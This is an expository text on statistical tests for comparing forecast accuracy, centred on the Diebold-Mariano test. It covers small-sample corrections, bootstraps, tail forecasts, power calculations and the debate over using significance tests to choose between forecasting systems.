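In the usual theory, the included lags become a negligible share of the record as it grows, so the variance estimate converges to the true value and the normal distribution applies. But with 40 months of data and five lags, that share is an eighth. In 2005, Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang calculated the distribution the statistic follows if the share stays fixed as the record grows. It has heavier tails than the normal because the error in the variance estimate never disappears.

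Coroneo and Iacone (2020) applied this theory to the DM test in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*. Their first version uses Bartlett weights:

1. Choose a bandwidth M, such as √T rounded down, and give the autocovariance at lag j a weight of 1 − j/M.
2. Compute the DM statistic in the usual way.
3. Compute b = M/T and compare the statistic with 1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³ instead of 1.96.

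The critical value is 2.08 with 128 forecasts and M = 5, 2.41 with 40 forecasts and M = 6, and 4.81 when M equals T, the number of forecasts.

The second version estimates the long-run variance from the slowest cycles in the differentials. The cycle with j = 1 completes one full wave over the record, the cycle with j = 2 completes two, and so on. The analyst measures the strength of the m slowest cycles and averages them:

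ω̂² = (1/m) Σ (1/T)[(Σ dₜ cos(2πjt/T))² + (Σ dₜ sin(2πjt/T))²],

where the outer sum runs over j = 1, …, m and the inner sums over all T periods. Slow cycles are the relevant ones because fast ones mostly cancel out in an average. The estimate is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. Each cycle contributes two roughly independent pieces of information, a cosine term and a sine term, so the statistic approximately follows Student's t with 2m degrees of freedom. Coroneo and Iacone set m to the cube root of T, rounded down. For 40 forecasts, m is 3 and the critical value is 2.45.

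Using more lags in one version, or fewer cycles in the other, brings the false-rejection rate closer to its target but reduces power. Coroneo and Iacone chose the bandwidths that best balanced these effects in preliminary simulations.

Coroneo and Iacone then simulated one-step forecasts with increasingly autocorrelated errors. The DM test that ignored autocovariances falsely rejected equal accuracy up to 13 percent of the time with 120 forecasts, and Bartlett weights with normal critical values only partly solved the problem. Both fixed-smoothing versions kept false rejections near 5 percent, even with 40 forecasts, which is the main reason Coroneo and Iacone recommend them. These versions also lost very little power with 120 forecasts.

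The improvement depends on changing the critical values as well as the estimator. In Shin and Schor's simulations, increasing the number of Bartlett lags from 3 to 11 while keeping normal critical values raised the false-rejection rate at h = 1 from 5.9 to 9.9 percent, because the extra lags added noise that normal critical values do not account for. Fixed-smoothing critical values with the same 11 lags lowered the rate to 4.4 percent. Harvey and colleagues combined the slow-cycle estimator with Student's t on T − 1 degrees of freedom. In the cases where Bartlett weights did worst, this removed only about half of the excess rejections.

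The choice of version can change the outcome of real comparisons. Coroneo and Iacone tested the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters against a no-change forecast of euro-area growth one year ahead, using 44 quarterly observations. The original statistic was 2.09, significant at the 5 percent level. The fixed-smoothing statistics were 1.84 and 1.54, and neither was significant even at the 10 percent level.

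Fixed-smoothing versions do not always make rejection harder, as the twelve-month example demonstrates:

| Version | Statistic | 5% critical value | Rejects equal accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.12 | 1.96 | Yes |
| HLN correction | 1.86 | 2.20 | No |
| Bartlett weights, M = 3, fixed-smoothing | 2.94 | 2.72 | Yes |
| Two slowest cycles, fixed-smoothing | 4.20 | 2.78 | Yes |
| Slowest cycle only, fixed-smoothing | 4.25 | 4.30 | No |

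The differentials in this example peak in months 1, 5 and 9. If that four-month pattern is real, highs and lows offset each other and the average is more precise than the HLN version implies. The fixed-smoothing versions account for this pattern, but the HLN version does not because it uses only the lag-1 autocovariance. However, three repetitions are too few to tell a real pattern from a coincidence. A planner who ran all five versions and reported one that rejects would have a false-rejection rate much higher than 5 percent, so the planner should choose the version before seeing the results.

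### Bootstrap versions

Like White's reality check, a bootstrap version of the DM test relies on artificial records built from blocks of the real one instead of on a theoretical distribution. Coroneo and Iacone used these steps:

1. Draw a random starting month and a random block length, from 1 up to twice the fourth root of T (with the root rounded down), and copy that block of consecutive differentials. A block that runs past the end of the record continues from the beginning.
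2. Add more blocks until the artificial record has T differentials.
3. Compute its DM statistic after subtracting the real record's average from the artificial one, so that the null hypothesis holds.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the statistics' absolute values as the critical value.

In their simulations, this method controlled false rejections about as well as the fixed-smoothing versions and had similar power. However, it takes more computing, and its results vary slightly with the random draws.

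With 40 forecasts, the blocks are also at most four months long. The errors of year-ahead forecasts can be correlated across eleven months, and blocks this short destroy most of that correlation. Coroneo and Iacone later cautioned in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* that even the bootstrap is reliable only when the dependence is not too strong for the length of the record. A bootstrap also cannot produce an event that the record does not contain, so if a company's 40 months of data include no supply crisis, none of the 10,000 artificial records will include one.

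### Long records with few informative events

A record of thousands of forecasts can still be too short if the comparison depends on rare events. Planners face this problem when they forecast extreme demand, for example to set a stock level that daily demand should exceed only 1 percent of the time. That level is a forecast of a quantile, the 99th percentile of daily demand. The standard loss function for it assigns a loss of 0.01 for each unit the forecast is above demand and 0.99 for each unit it is below.

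Suppose one system always forecasts 100 units and another always forecasts 120. On any day when demand is below 100, the loss differential is 0.01 × (100 − 120) = −0.2, a small advantage for the lower forecast that the planner could have calculated in advance. On any day when demand is above 120, the differential is +19.8, a large advantage for the higher forecast. Only days when demand exceeds at least one of the forecasts, known as exceedances, provide any information about which is better.

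Suppose that demand jumps above 120 on 1 percent of days, independently, and is otherwise below 100. The two forecasts then have the same expected loss. The chance of no jumps in 250 days is 8.1 percent. In that case the differential is −0.2 every day, its estimated variance is zero, and the DM test rejects equal accuracy in favour of the lower forecast with apparent certainty. The test rejects in favour of the higher forecast only if there are at least eight jumps, which has a probability of about 0.4 percent. Both probabilities should be 2.5 percent.

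The test can also favour the worse forecast when the sample misses rare jumps. If the jumps come on 2 percent of days, the higher forecast is better, but a sample of 100 days has a 13 percent chance of containing none.

Coelho (2026) proves in *Comparing tail forecasts* that when exceedances are scarce, the DM test can reject equal accuracy in favor of the less cautious forecast, whichever forecast is better. The probability of this is at least roughly the probability that the sample contains no exceedances. The effective sample size is the number of exceedances, not the number of forecasts. Comparing more extreme quantiles therefore requires a longer record, but about the same number of exceedances.

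The usual corrections do not help. Coelho simulated pairs of prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the outcome 99 percent of the time, and gave both intervals the same expected loss. The table shows how often each version of the test declared the narrower interval better, which should happen 2.5 percent of the time.

| Errors and number of forecasts | Expected outcomes outside the narrower interval | Original | HLN | Fixed-smoothing | Bootstrap |
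|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 250 | 7 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 10.8% | 0.8% |
| Heavy-tailed, 250 | 4 | 18.6% | 18.4% | 17.4% | 6.4% |
| Normal, 1,000 | 29 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Heavy-tailed, 1,000 | 16 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Heavy-tailed, 4,000 | 63 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 2.9% |

The HLN and fixed-smoothing versions correct the standard error, but the main problem here is skew in the differentials. Most slightly favour the narrower interval, and a few strongly favour the wider one. Coelho's bootstrap mostly solves this because the resampled statistics are skewed in the same way. Across all the simulations, the original test wrongly favoured the narrower interval more than twice as often as intended whenever fewer than 25 outcomes were expected to fall outside that interval. With heavy-tailed errors, this also happened in some cases where up to 63 were expected to fall outside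 it.

Coelho found the same bias in forecasts of extreme losses on seven stock indices. At the 97.5 percent level, 18.4 percent of the significant results favouring the less cautious model in 250-day windows contradicted the ranking on all the other days, against 6.9 percent of those favouring the more cautious one. A bootstrap that resampled ten-day blocks brought these rates closer together, to 12.9 and 9.5 percent. At the 99 percent level, the bootstrap left a larger gap, with rates of 14.2 and 6.3 percent.

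A company comparing forecasts of the 95th percentile of monthly demand would expect fewer than two exceedances in three years. Coelho also proves that no test with a guaranteed error rate can have much power with so few exceedances, so the bootstrap would not solve the problem. Pooling products adds exceedances, but those with a shared cause, such as a heatwave, together provide little more information than a single one.

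### Which version to use

The simulations support different versions for different records, as long as the differentials are not so strongly autocorrelated that every version fails.

| Record | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| One step ahead, little autocorrelation in the differentials | HLN correction |
| One step ahead, clear autocorrelation | Fixed-smoothing, either version |
| Several steps ahead, about 16 forecasts or more | Fixed-smoothing, with m the cube root of T |
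| Four or more steps ahead, about 8 forecasts | Fixed-smoothing with the slowest cycle only, which has low power |
| Extreme quantiles, fewer than about 25 exceedances | Bootstrap, with caution; no test if there are only a handful |

Researchers disagree most about one-step forecasts. Harvey and colleagues recommend the HLN correction for them because it has more power than the slow-cycle version, 82 percent against 66 percent with 16 forecasts in their simulations. But they simulated one-step errors without autocorrelation, which real errors often have. Coroneo and Iacone compared professional forecasts of current-quarter US unemployment with a no-change forecast from 2007 to 2016, and the loss differentials had a quarter-to-quarter autocorrelation of 0.67. The original test makes no allowance for autocorrelation in one-step forecasts and gave a statistic of 2.83. With Bartlett weights the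 statistic was 1.81, below the fixed-smoothing critical value of 2.41. The HLN correction would have barely changed the original result, since its factor for 40 one-step forecasts is 0.99.

Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing results whenever the versions disagree. That advice is sound for short records, and following it did not reduce power in their simulations once they had equalised the false-rejection rates. The advice is less convincing for long records. In a second design, where the h − 1 rule included exactly the right lags, the original test falsely rejected 4.9 percent of the time with 1,000 one-step forecasts, while the fixed-smoothing version with Bartlett weights did so 6.8 percent of the time.

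Researchers also disagree on the bandwidth. For 40 forecasts, Coroneo and Iacone's rule gives M = 6, while Shin and Schor's default, 1.3√T rounded up, gives 9. Shin and Schor's software plots whether the test rejects equal accuracy at each of a range of bandwidths, along with the estimated distortion in the false-rejection rate and the loss of power. For the survey's current-quarter forecasts of output growth from 2007 to 2016, the test rejected equal accuracy only when M was 3 or less. For the survey's forecasts of unemployment four quarters ahead from 1987 to 1996, it rejected at every bandwidth they tried.

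## How the number of forecasts drives the verdict

When two forecasts are equally accurate, a suitably corrected DM test rejects about 5 percent of the time, whatever the length of the record. When one forecast is better, the rejection rate can lie anywhere between 5 and 100 percent, and the number of forecasts has a lot to do with where. The reason is the square root of T in

DM = √T × (d̄/ω̂).

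As a record grows, the standardised difference d̄/ω̂ settles near its true value, but √T keeps growing.

### How many forecasts a comparison needs

Call the true standardised difference δ. In a reasonably long record, the DM statistic varies around √T × δ with a standard deviation of about 1. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects when the statistic passes 1.96, and a normal variable has an 80 percent chance of exceeding a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. For 80 percent power, a common target, √T × δ therefore has to equal 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, which gives

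T = (2.80/δ)².

A standardised difference of 0.3 requires about 88 periods, 0.2 requires 196, and 0.02 requires 19,600. Halving the difference quadruples the number of periods required. The next table gives the power for record lengths that a planner with monthly forecasts might have.

| True standardised difference | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 8% | 11% | 19% |
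| 0.2 | 11% | 16% | 28% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 31% | 55% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 69% | 93% | over 99% |

These figures are somewhat too high for the shortest records because they are calculated as if the long-run variance were known. With 12 independent one-step forecasts and a standardised difference of 0.5, the t-test, which estimates the variance, has a power of about 35 percent rather than 41 percent. Coelho checked the same kind of formula by simulating comparisons of prediction intervals. At the record length the formula gives for 80 percent power, the DM test's actual power was between 74 and 84 percent, as long as the record contained plenty of exceedances.

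For the planner whose new system had an average advantage of 2 units, with a standard deviation of 5 and no autocorrelation, the standardised difference was 0.4. Detecting a difference of that size with 80 percent power takes 49 months of forecasts. If each month's deviation from the average were half the previous month's plus a new shock, the long-run variance would triple, and the test would need 147 months.

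Few companies can wait twelve years, but some can shorten the wait by averaging across products. Suppose a new system has the same small advantage on each of 200 products, with a standardised difference of 0.1. Testing one product would take 784 months. If the products' differentials have a correlation of 0.1, averaging them within each month cuts the variance to about a tenth of a single product's, so the test needs 82 months. Even an unlimited number of products would only reduce this to 78 months, because averaging doesn't remove the variance that the products share.

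The difference in the formula should be one that the planner would want to detect, chosen before the trial. Inserting the observed difference afterwards to check whether the test had enough power adds no information beyond the p-value. A DM statistic of exactly 1.96 always gives a calculated power of about 50 percent, and a smaller one always gives less. Power analysis is more useful beforehand. *Detecting improvements in forecast correlation skill* proposes one for seasonal temperature forecasts, to find the minimum number of samples that can reliably reveal an improvement when the competing forecasts are strongly correlated.

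Low power also distorts significant results. With 12 months of forecasts, the DM statistic exceeds 1.96 only if the observed standardised difference is at least 1.96/√12, or 0.57. If the true difference is 0.2, every significant result in favour of the better system puts its advantage at 2.8 times the true value or more, and about 4 percent of all significant results favour the worse system. A planner who budgets savings from such a trial will probably save less than expected, even though the new system is better.

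### Ashley's simulations of short records

Ashley studied how large an observed improvement has to be to be statistically significant. He simulated pairs of forecast-error series with equal variances, so any difference was due to chance. Each error was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a new shock, and the two series shared enough of their shocks to produce a chosen correlation. He generated up to a million pairs for each case, computed the ratio of the two sample variances for each pair, and found the ratio that only 5 percent of pairs exceeded. The errors averaged zero, so this is in effect a ratio of mean squared errors.

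| Correlation between the two forecasts' errors | Autocorrelation of each forecast's errors | T = 20 | T = 40 | T = 80 | T = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.40 |

With 20 forecasts, errors correlated at 0.9 and no autocorrelation, the ratio of mean squared errors has to exceed 1.41, so the better forecast's mean squared error must be at least 29 percent smaller. The required reduction is 21 percent with 40 forecasts and 15 percent with 80. It is much larger when the errors are less correlated, because less of the chance variation cancels out. Heavier-tailed errors barely changed the thresholds at a correlation of 0.9.

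Ashley concluded that a 20 percent reduction typically needs more than 100 observations to be significant. That reduction is a ratio of 1.25, which the table reaches at 160 observations when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 0.9 and no autocorrelation, somewhat more than 40 observations are enough. His conclusion is too pessimistic for two systems that make nearly the same mistakes, and about right for systems that work quite differently.

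The ratios are one-sided critical values for an observed improvement, not power figures for the DM test. If a system's true improvement only just equals the critical value, the observed one will fall short about half the time. Power requires a longer record. For unbiased, normally distributed errors with variances σ₁² and σ₂², a correlation of r and no autocorrelation, the variance of the squared-error differential is

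ω² = 2σ₁⁴ + 2σ₂⁴ − 4r²σ₁²σ₂².

Dividing the difference between the two variances by ω gives the standardised difference, and the power formula then gives the approximate number of forecasts that a two-sided DM test needs for 80 percent power:

| True reduction in mean squared error | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 62 |
| 20% | 490 | 135 |
| 10% | 2,100 | 550 |
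| 5% | 9,000 | 2,300 |

Ashley's first example with real data used 96 quarterly forecasts of US stock price growth. A simple time-series model had a mean squared error 8 percent lower than a forecast of constant growth (DM test p-value 0.22) and 16 percent lower than a forecast of no growth (p-value 0.06). The model's errors had a correlation of 0.83 with those of each naive forecast, so under the assumptions above, reliably detecting a true 8 percent reduction would take about 1,400 quarters, or 350 years, of data.

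His second example seems to contradict this. Two models of US wheat consumption, one using Kansas City prices and the other Chicago prices, had errors with a correlation of 0.99. The Kansas City model's mean squared error was 19 percent smaller over only 16 quarters, and a bootstrap test gave a p-value between 0.003 and 0.03. Both models had large errors in one quarter of 1996, however. Without that quarter, the reduction was still 15 percent, but the p-value rose to between 0.03 and 0.14. When two forecasts are very similar, a short record can reveal a difference in accuracy, but one unusual period can account for much of the apparent evidence.

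### Why "not significant" does not mean "equally accurate"

Suppose a company tests five new systems for twelve months each, and all five are better than the current one by a standardised difference of 0.3. Each test has an 18 percent chance of detecting the improvement, so the company should expect to miss about four of the five. If its analysts report each non-significant result as "no improvement", the company will discard those better systems.

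Even a record that looks long can have this problem. In its share-index study, *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* found no significant difference in accuracy between its neural networks and the naive forecast with 966 days of data. One network's mean squared error was 79.5 squared index points higher than the naive forecast's, and its DM statistic of 1.35 implies a standard error of about 59. A test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 2.80 standard errors, here about 165 squared index points. That is 6 percent of the naive forecast's mean squared error and about twice the observed difference. The paper also attributes the result to a lack of power rather than equal accuracy.

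A non-significant result is more informative when the test had high power. If a trial had a 95 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 5 units and did not find one, an advantage that large is unlikely. Confidence intervals and equivalence tests formalize this reasoning. A p-value of 0.40 alone cannot rule out a large advantage, because it could come from a precise estimate close to zero or from a large difference that the record was too short to measure.

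### How a long record makes a small difference significant

Suppose two systems forecast hourly demand. Their mean squared errors are 100 and 99, so their root mean squared errors are 10.00 and 9.95 units. The long-run standard deviation of the loss differential is 50, so the standardised difference is 1/50, or 0.02. The table shows the typical DM test result as the number of forecasts grows.

| Number of hourly forecasts | Time covered | Expected DM statistic | p-value at that statistic | Chance of a significant result |
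|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 days | 0.2 | 0.84 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 0.6 | 0.53 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 14 months | 2.0 | 0.05 | 52% |
| 43,800 | 5 years | 4.2 | 0.00003 | 99% |

The second system is better by the same 0.05 units in every row. An analyst would probably report no significant difference after four days and overwhelming evidence of one after five years. Both reports would be correct, but neither would help a manager decide whether 0.05 units is worth paying for.

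If the loss differential has a long-run standard deviation of 50, a fall in mean squared error from 100 to 90 over 100 periods gives a DM statistic of 2.0, and so does a fall from 100 to 99 over 10,000 periods. Ranking candidate systems by their p-values is therefore unsafe, particularly if some have longer records than others.

Two systems that work differently will almost never have exactly the same expected loss. If the loss differential meets the test's assumptions, the test will therefore reject equal accuracy in nearly every comparison once the record is long enough, and the rejection mostly shows that the record was long. The five years of data are still valuable because they reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.24. The analyst then knows that the improvement in mean squared error is close to 1 and not, for example, 5, and needs that estimate to calculate costs.

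### Thousands of errors from one company

Companies can quickly reach such large numbers of forecasts by forecasting each customer or product separately. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, used planning data from Field Nation, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians. The company's existing method forecasts the monthly value of completed work from the same month a year earlier, adjusted for recent momentum. When the researchers forecast the market total, the DM test used 126 errors per method, and none of the 18 alternatives was significantly better than the existing method. When they forecast 1,887 customers separately, the test used 66,068 errors, and 19 of 24 alternatives were significantly better.

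Islam and Mohammed found the same pattern in M5, a public dataset of Walmart sales. None of six alternatives significantly beat a similar baseline when the test used 120 errors for total sales, but all six did when it used almost 1.4 million errors for individual items in individual stores. They concluded that in a large enough panel, statistical significance is uninformative because everything is significant.

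Their results are weaker evidence for this than the arithmetic is, because the forecasting problem changed along with the number of errors. Customers' fluctuations largely cancel in the market total, leaving a smooth seasonal series that the existing method forecasts well. It ranked second of 19 methods on the total but 23rd of 25 on individual customers, so the alternatives had a much larger advantage to detect at the customer level. The 66,068 errors were also far from independent. But when Islam and Mohammed averaged the loss differentials across customers within each month, all 19 alternatives were still significantly better with only 25 observations, so the significance did not depend on the large number of errors.

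A check on random samples of 304 Walmart series, about 1 percent of the full set, helps separate the two explanations. The baseline ranked last in every sample, but the number of alternatives that significantly beat it varied between three and six. The ranking came from the kind of series, and the number of errors affected how many differences reached significance.

A small p-value can be a poor guide to how much a forecast has improved. In the customer forecasts, the machine learning method LightGBM had an average scaled error 17 percent below the existing method's on the squared-error measure that the company uses to choose methods. But LightGBM was significantly worse on the DM test, which used absolute errors, with a p-value of 0.0096.

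The gap in average rank that two methods need to differ significantly shrinks with the square root of the number of series, just as the standard error does in a DM test. A long enough list of products will therefore make even a tiny difference in average rank significant. Islam and Mohammed recommend reporting average ranks and the required gap because they say these do not inflate with the number of series, but that is true only of the ranks. In their own data, the gap widened from 0.37 to 0.92 when they kept only one forecasting date per customer, about a sixth of the data.

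### Testing again as forecasts arrive

A planner running a trial often repeats the test each month as results come in and stops once the new system is significantly better. This makes the number of forecasts depend on the results, which invalidates the usual p-value. If two systems are equally accurate, their differentials are independent, and the planner tests at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 14 percent. With 20 tests it is about 25 percent, and with no limit on the number of tests a false rejection is eventually certain.

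Coelho offers an alternative for prediction intervals and quantile forecasts, where the two forecasts limit how large the loss differential can be. His method produces a range for the average differential that remains valid however often the user checks it, so the user can stop as soon as the range excludes zero. In his simulations, however, the method needed 1.9 to 3.3 times as many forecasts as a single DM test to reach the same power. A planner who can wait will usually do better to set the trial length in advance from the power formula and test once at the end.

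## Whether a significance test should decide which forecast to use

At the end of a trial, a planner has to choose between two forecasts. They can pick the one with the lower average loss, or keep the current system unless the new one is significantly better. These rules lead to different choices when the new system has the lower average loss but the p-value is above 0.05, which happens often in short trials because the test has low power.

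### The case for requiring significance

In a 2002 survey of macroeconomic forecasting, Robert Fildes and Herman Stekler stated the usual view that, whatever the benchmark, the difference between two sets of errors "should be tested for statistical significance" (quoted in Kunst).

The main reason to require a significant difference before switching forecasting systems is to avoid switching because of chance differences in accuracy. Suppose a company reviews two equally accurate systems every year, using only that year's forecasts. If it always picks the one with the lower average loss, it will switch about every other year and gain no accuracy. If it also requires a two-sided p-value below 0.05, it will switch about once in 40 years. Each switch can mean new software, retraining, and months in which buyers don't yet know the new system's typical mistakes.

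Some statisticians also want to avoid needlessly complex models. In 1988, H. Linhart devised a significance test for differences in the AIC, which penalises extra parameters. He suggested preferring the simpler of two models unless it was significantly worse.

### Kunst's objections

Kunst argues that choosing a forecast is a decision rather than a hypothesis to test. In professional forecasting, he writes, a more sophisticated model costs little extra to use, and institutions' directors may even prefer one for the sake of their reputation. The forecaster therefore has no reason to favour the simple model and only needs to find the best one. The AIC always picks a model, but a significance test can fail to rank the two, a range of results Kunst calls a "demilitarized zone". In one simulation with ten forecasts per comparison, he estimated that a researcher would be unable to choose between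 two simple models in about 90 percent of cases.

Kunst also finds the null hypothesis of exactly equal accuracy implausible, because two forecasting models are different approximations to a complicated economy. A Bayesian would test for exact equality only after giving it some prior probability, which Kunst sees no reason to do. Costantini and Kunst add that a fixed 5 percent threshold implicitly gives the null hypothesis the most weight in small samples, so it favors the benchmark most when there is least evidence.

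A two-sided test can be useful even if two forecasts are never exactly equally accurate. A planner may not know which one is better, and can use the test to judge whether the record is long enough to tell.

Kunst's remaining objection is that the test repeats a check already made, because comparing errors on new data already penalises useless parameters. *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2018) expresses such penalties as significance levels for nested models. In large samples, choosing by the AIC is equivalent to testing at a level of almost 16 percent. In the paper's simulations, choosing the model with the lower forecast error was equivalent to testing at roughly 20 percent. Adding a 5 percent test makes the choice much more conservative.

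That argument applies best to a researcher deciding whether to add a parameter. When a planner compares two finished forecasts that are equally accurate, each has the lower average loss half the time, so choosing the one with the lower loss provides no built-in caution.

### Simulations of the two rules

Costantini and Kunst first compared the rules in 2011, using artificial records. Their benchmark was an autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own recent values, and the rival was an ARMA model, which also uses recent forecast errors. They used both models to forecast the second half of each record one period at a time. They then applied each rule to those results to choose a model, and used the chosen model to forecast one further observation. Under the test rule, they chose the ARMA model only if its advantage was significant at the 5 percent level.

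The table shows how the test rule's forecasts compared with those from simply choosing the lower mean squared error.

| Source of the artificial data | 100 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|
| ARMA process that the rival model matches | Worse at almost every setting | Mostly worse, but by less |
| More complex ARMA process, 48 settings | Better at 34, worse at 10 | Better at 25, worse at 12 |
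| Nonlinear model of US output growth, 1,000 records | Better in 123, worse in 122 | Better in 106, worse in 118 |
| Model of UK inflation | Mean squared error 5% higher | Mean squared error 1% higher |

The test rule chooses the benchmark more often, so it helps when the benchmark is the better forecast. In the second row, the autoregressive model usually forecast better than its rival, so keeping it helped. At the few of these settings where the rival matched the data, the test rule raised the mean squared error by up to 5.5 percent. Elsewhere it lowered the error by at most about 3.5 percent, and at most settings the rules differed by less than 1 percent. In the third row, Costantini and Kunst remark that the test helped as much as tossing a coin. The split of 106 to 118 is well within what chance would produce.

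The change in the inflation results between the two versions of the study supports this explanation. In the 2011 version, the ARMA model was more accurate, and the test rule chose it too rarely. In the 2018 version, the autoregressive model was more accurate, and the test rule lowered the mean squared error by 1 percent with 100 observations and 4 percent with 200. The 2018 conclusion still describes the test as harmful in this case, which contradicts the new figures.

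Kunst had found the same dependence on the benchmark in his 2003 simulations. With an autoregressive benchmark, adding the test often improved the forecasts, because that model's forecasts were the most robust. With a moving-average benchmark, the test improved forecasts for series that suited that model and worsened them for other series. A planner who requires a significant difference before switching therefore favors the current system. This is reasonable if the system has a long record of good forecasts, but not if the company kept it only out of habit.

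The 2018 version also tried other tests. With nested models and 50 observations, a DM test with bootstrapped critical values improved the forecasts when the simpler model was correct or nearly so. With 100 observations, this advantage mostly disappeared. In the 48-setting design, the bootstrapped test was the worst rule at most settings with 100 observations. Giacomini and White's test was so conservative that using it almost always meant choosing the benchmark. The AIC did well with nested models but poorly on the nonlinear data. Costantini and Kunst conclude that adding a significance test does not systematically improve accuracy, and their results show that it does not systematically reduce it either. None of the simulations included a cost of switching.

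Research on choosing a model's variables also casts doubt on the 5 percent threshold. *Selecting a model for forecasting* finds that including a variable improves forecasts when its noncentrality, roughly its expected t-statistic, exceeds 1, even if the economy changes abruptly around the time of the forecast. A t-statistic of 1 has a p-value of about 0.32. In *Statistical tests for variable selection* on R-bloggers, the forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman recommends replacing significance tests with the AIC or cross-validation, which checks a model on data not used to fit it.

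### Armstrong's case against all significance tests

Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, went further than Kunst and argued that significance tests do harm even when researchers carry them out correctly. He wrote that researchers choose null hypotheses for their simplicity rather than their importance to a decision, and that a significant result distracts them from the size of the improvement. Journals are also biased against papers that fail to reject the null hypothesis, which may contain important findings.

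His main example was the 2005 re-analysis of the M3 competition by Koning, Stekler and colleagues. The competition's organisers had concluded that averaging the forecasts of three methods improved accuracy, because the combined forecast's error was 4.7 percent lower than a typical component's. Koning and colleagues replied that the combined forecast's superiority "has not been proven". They saw this as a reason to test every comparison, since descriptive statistics alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

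Armstrong objected that they had tested a different claim, that the combined forecast beats even its best component. A forecaster seldom knows in advance which component will be best, so comparing against the typical component is more useful. He listed 30 earlier comparisons against the typical component. Combining reduced the error in every one, by 3.4 to 24.2 percent and by 12.5 percent on average. Some covered so few forecasts that a test might not have found a significant difference, but Armstrong argued that dismissing them for that reason would only have discarded information.

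He is right about the mismatch between the claim and the test, but combining forecasts is an unusually easy case for him. The absolute error of an average of several forecasts can never exceed the average of their absolute errors. If demand is 100 units and two systems forecast 90 and 120, their errors average 15 units, but the average forecast of 105 misses by only 5. For absolute error, only the size of the improvement was in doubt. A planner comparing a new system with an old one has no guarantee that the new one will be at least as accurate.

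A 2003 simulation by Paul Goodwin and Richard Lawton is closer to the planner's problem. They studied correcting systematic bias in judgmental forecasts. According to Armstrong, correcting every forecaster's bias gave more accurate results than correcting only the biases that a test found significant. Such a correction takes almost no effort, so skipping the insignificant ones saved little.

Keith Ord, Stekler and Goodwin each wrote a commentary on the paper. Armstrong replied in *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted* (2007) that all three agreed that researchers often misuse significance tests and that readers misinterpret even correct ones. Two of the three rejected his main point, that properly used tests are still unnecessary. In a comment published as Decision Science News' *Should you test for statistical significance?*, Armstrong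 wrote that two years earlier he had thought the tests useful in a few situations but now believed that nobody should ever use them.

Armstrong tells practitioners to ignore significance tests, but he accepts that tests might help to flag problems for decision makers or to decide whether a forecasting procedure should include a seasonal adjustment. He recommends confidence intervals as one alternative, and these rely on the same standard error as the DM test. A 95 percent interval for the average loss differential excludes zero exactly when the matching two-sided test rejects at the 5 percent level. A planner who follows Armstrong's advice still has to estimate the long-run variance properly, but gets a range of plausible differences instead of a decision to reject or not.

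### A free switch with a p-value of 0.2

The two rules disagree in the following case. A company has run a new forecasting system alongside its current one, and the new system had the lower average error. Loss is measured in euros to keep the arithmetic simple. The trial suggests that the new system would save €10,000 a year, with a standard error of €7,800, which gives a DM statistic of 1.28 and a two-sided p-value of 0.20. Both systems are already running, so switching only means loading a different column of numbers into the ordering program.

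The planner should normally switch to the new system. If the two systems are equally accurate, switching does no harm. If they are not, the trial gives some reason to think the new one is better. Waiting for a significant result would mean using the forecast with the worse record to avoid wrongly switching, which would do no more harm than wrongly keeping the old system.

A Bayesian calculation gives the same answer. If the planner considered every possible saving or loss equally plausible before the trial, the chance that the new system is better would be 90 percent and the expected saving €10,000 a year. At a p-value of 0.60, the chance would still be 70 percent. When switching is free and the planner has no prior opinion, the p-value affects how confident the planner should be, but not which forecast to use.

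This assumes that the advantage will last. *Forecast evaluation tests* distinguishes evaluating past forecasts from selecting one for the future, because past performance may be a poor guide when relative accuracy changes. A lower p-value would not solve that problem. If switching is free, the planner can keep recording both forecasts and switch back if the new one becomes less accurate than the old one.

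### Prior belief and the cost of switching

Planners usually do have an opinion. Suppose that, before the trial, a planner's belief about the yearly saving follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. If the trial's estimate is x with standard error s, the expected saving after the trial is

w·x + (1 − w)·m, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

A planner with τ = €5,000 and s = €7,800 gives the trial a weight of 0.29 and the earlier belief a weight of 0.71. The next table applies this weighting method to the same trial for planners with different earlier beliefs, then adds a switching cost of €5,000 a year, such as a €15,000 installation spread over three years of use.

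| Mean belief before the trial | Expected yearly saving after it | Chance that the new system is better | Switch if free? | Switch at €5,000 a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | €10,000 | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| €5,000 saving | €6,500 | 94% | Yes | Yes |
| No difference | €2,900 | 76% | Yes | No |
| €5,000 loss | −€600 | 44% | No | No |

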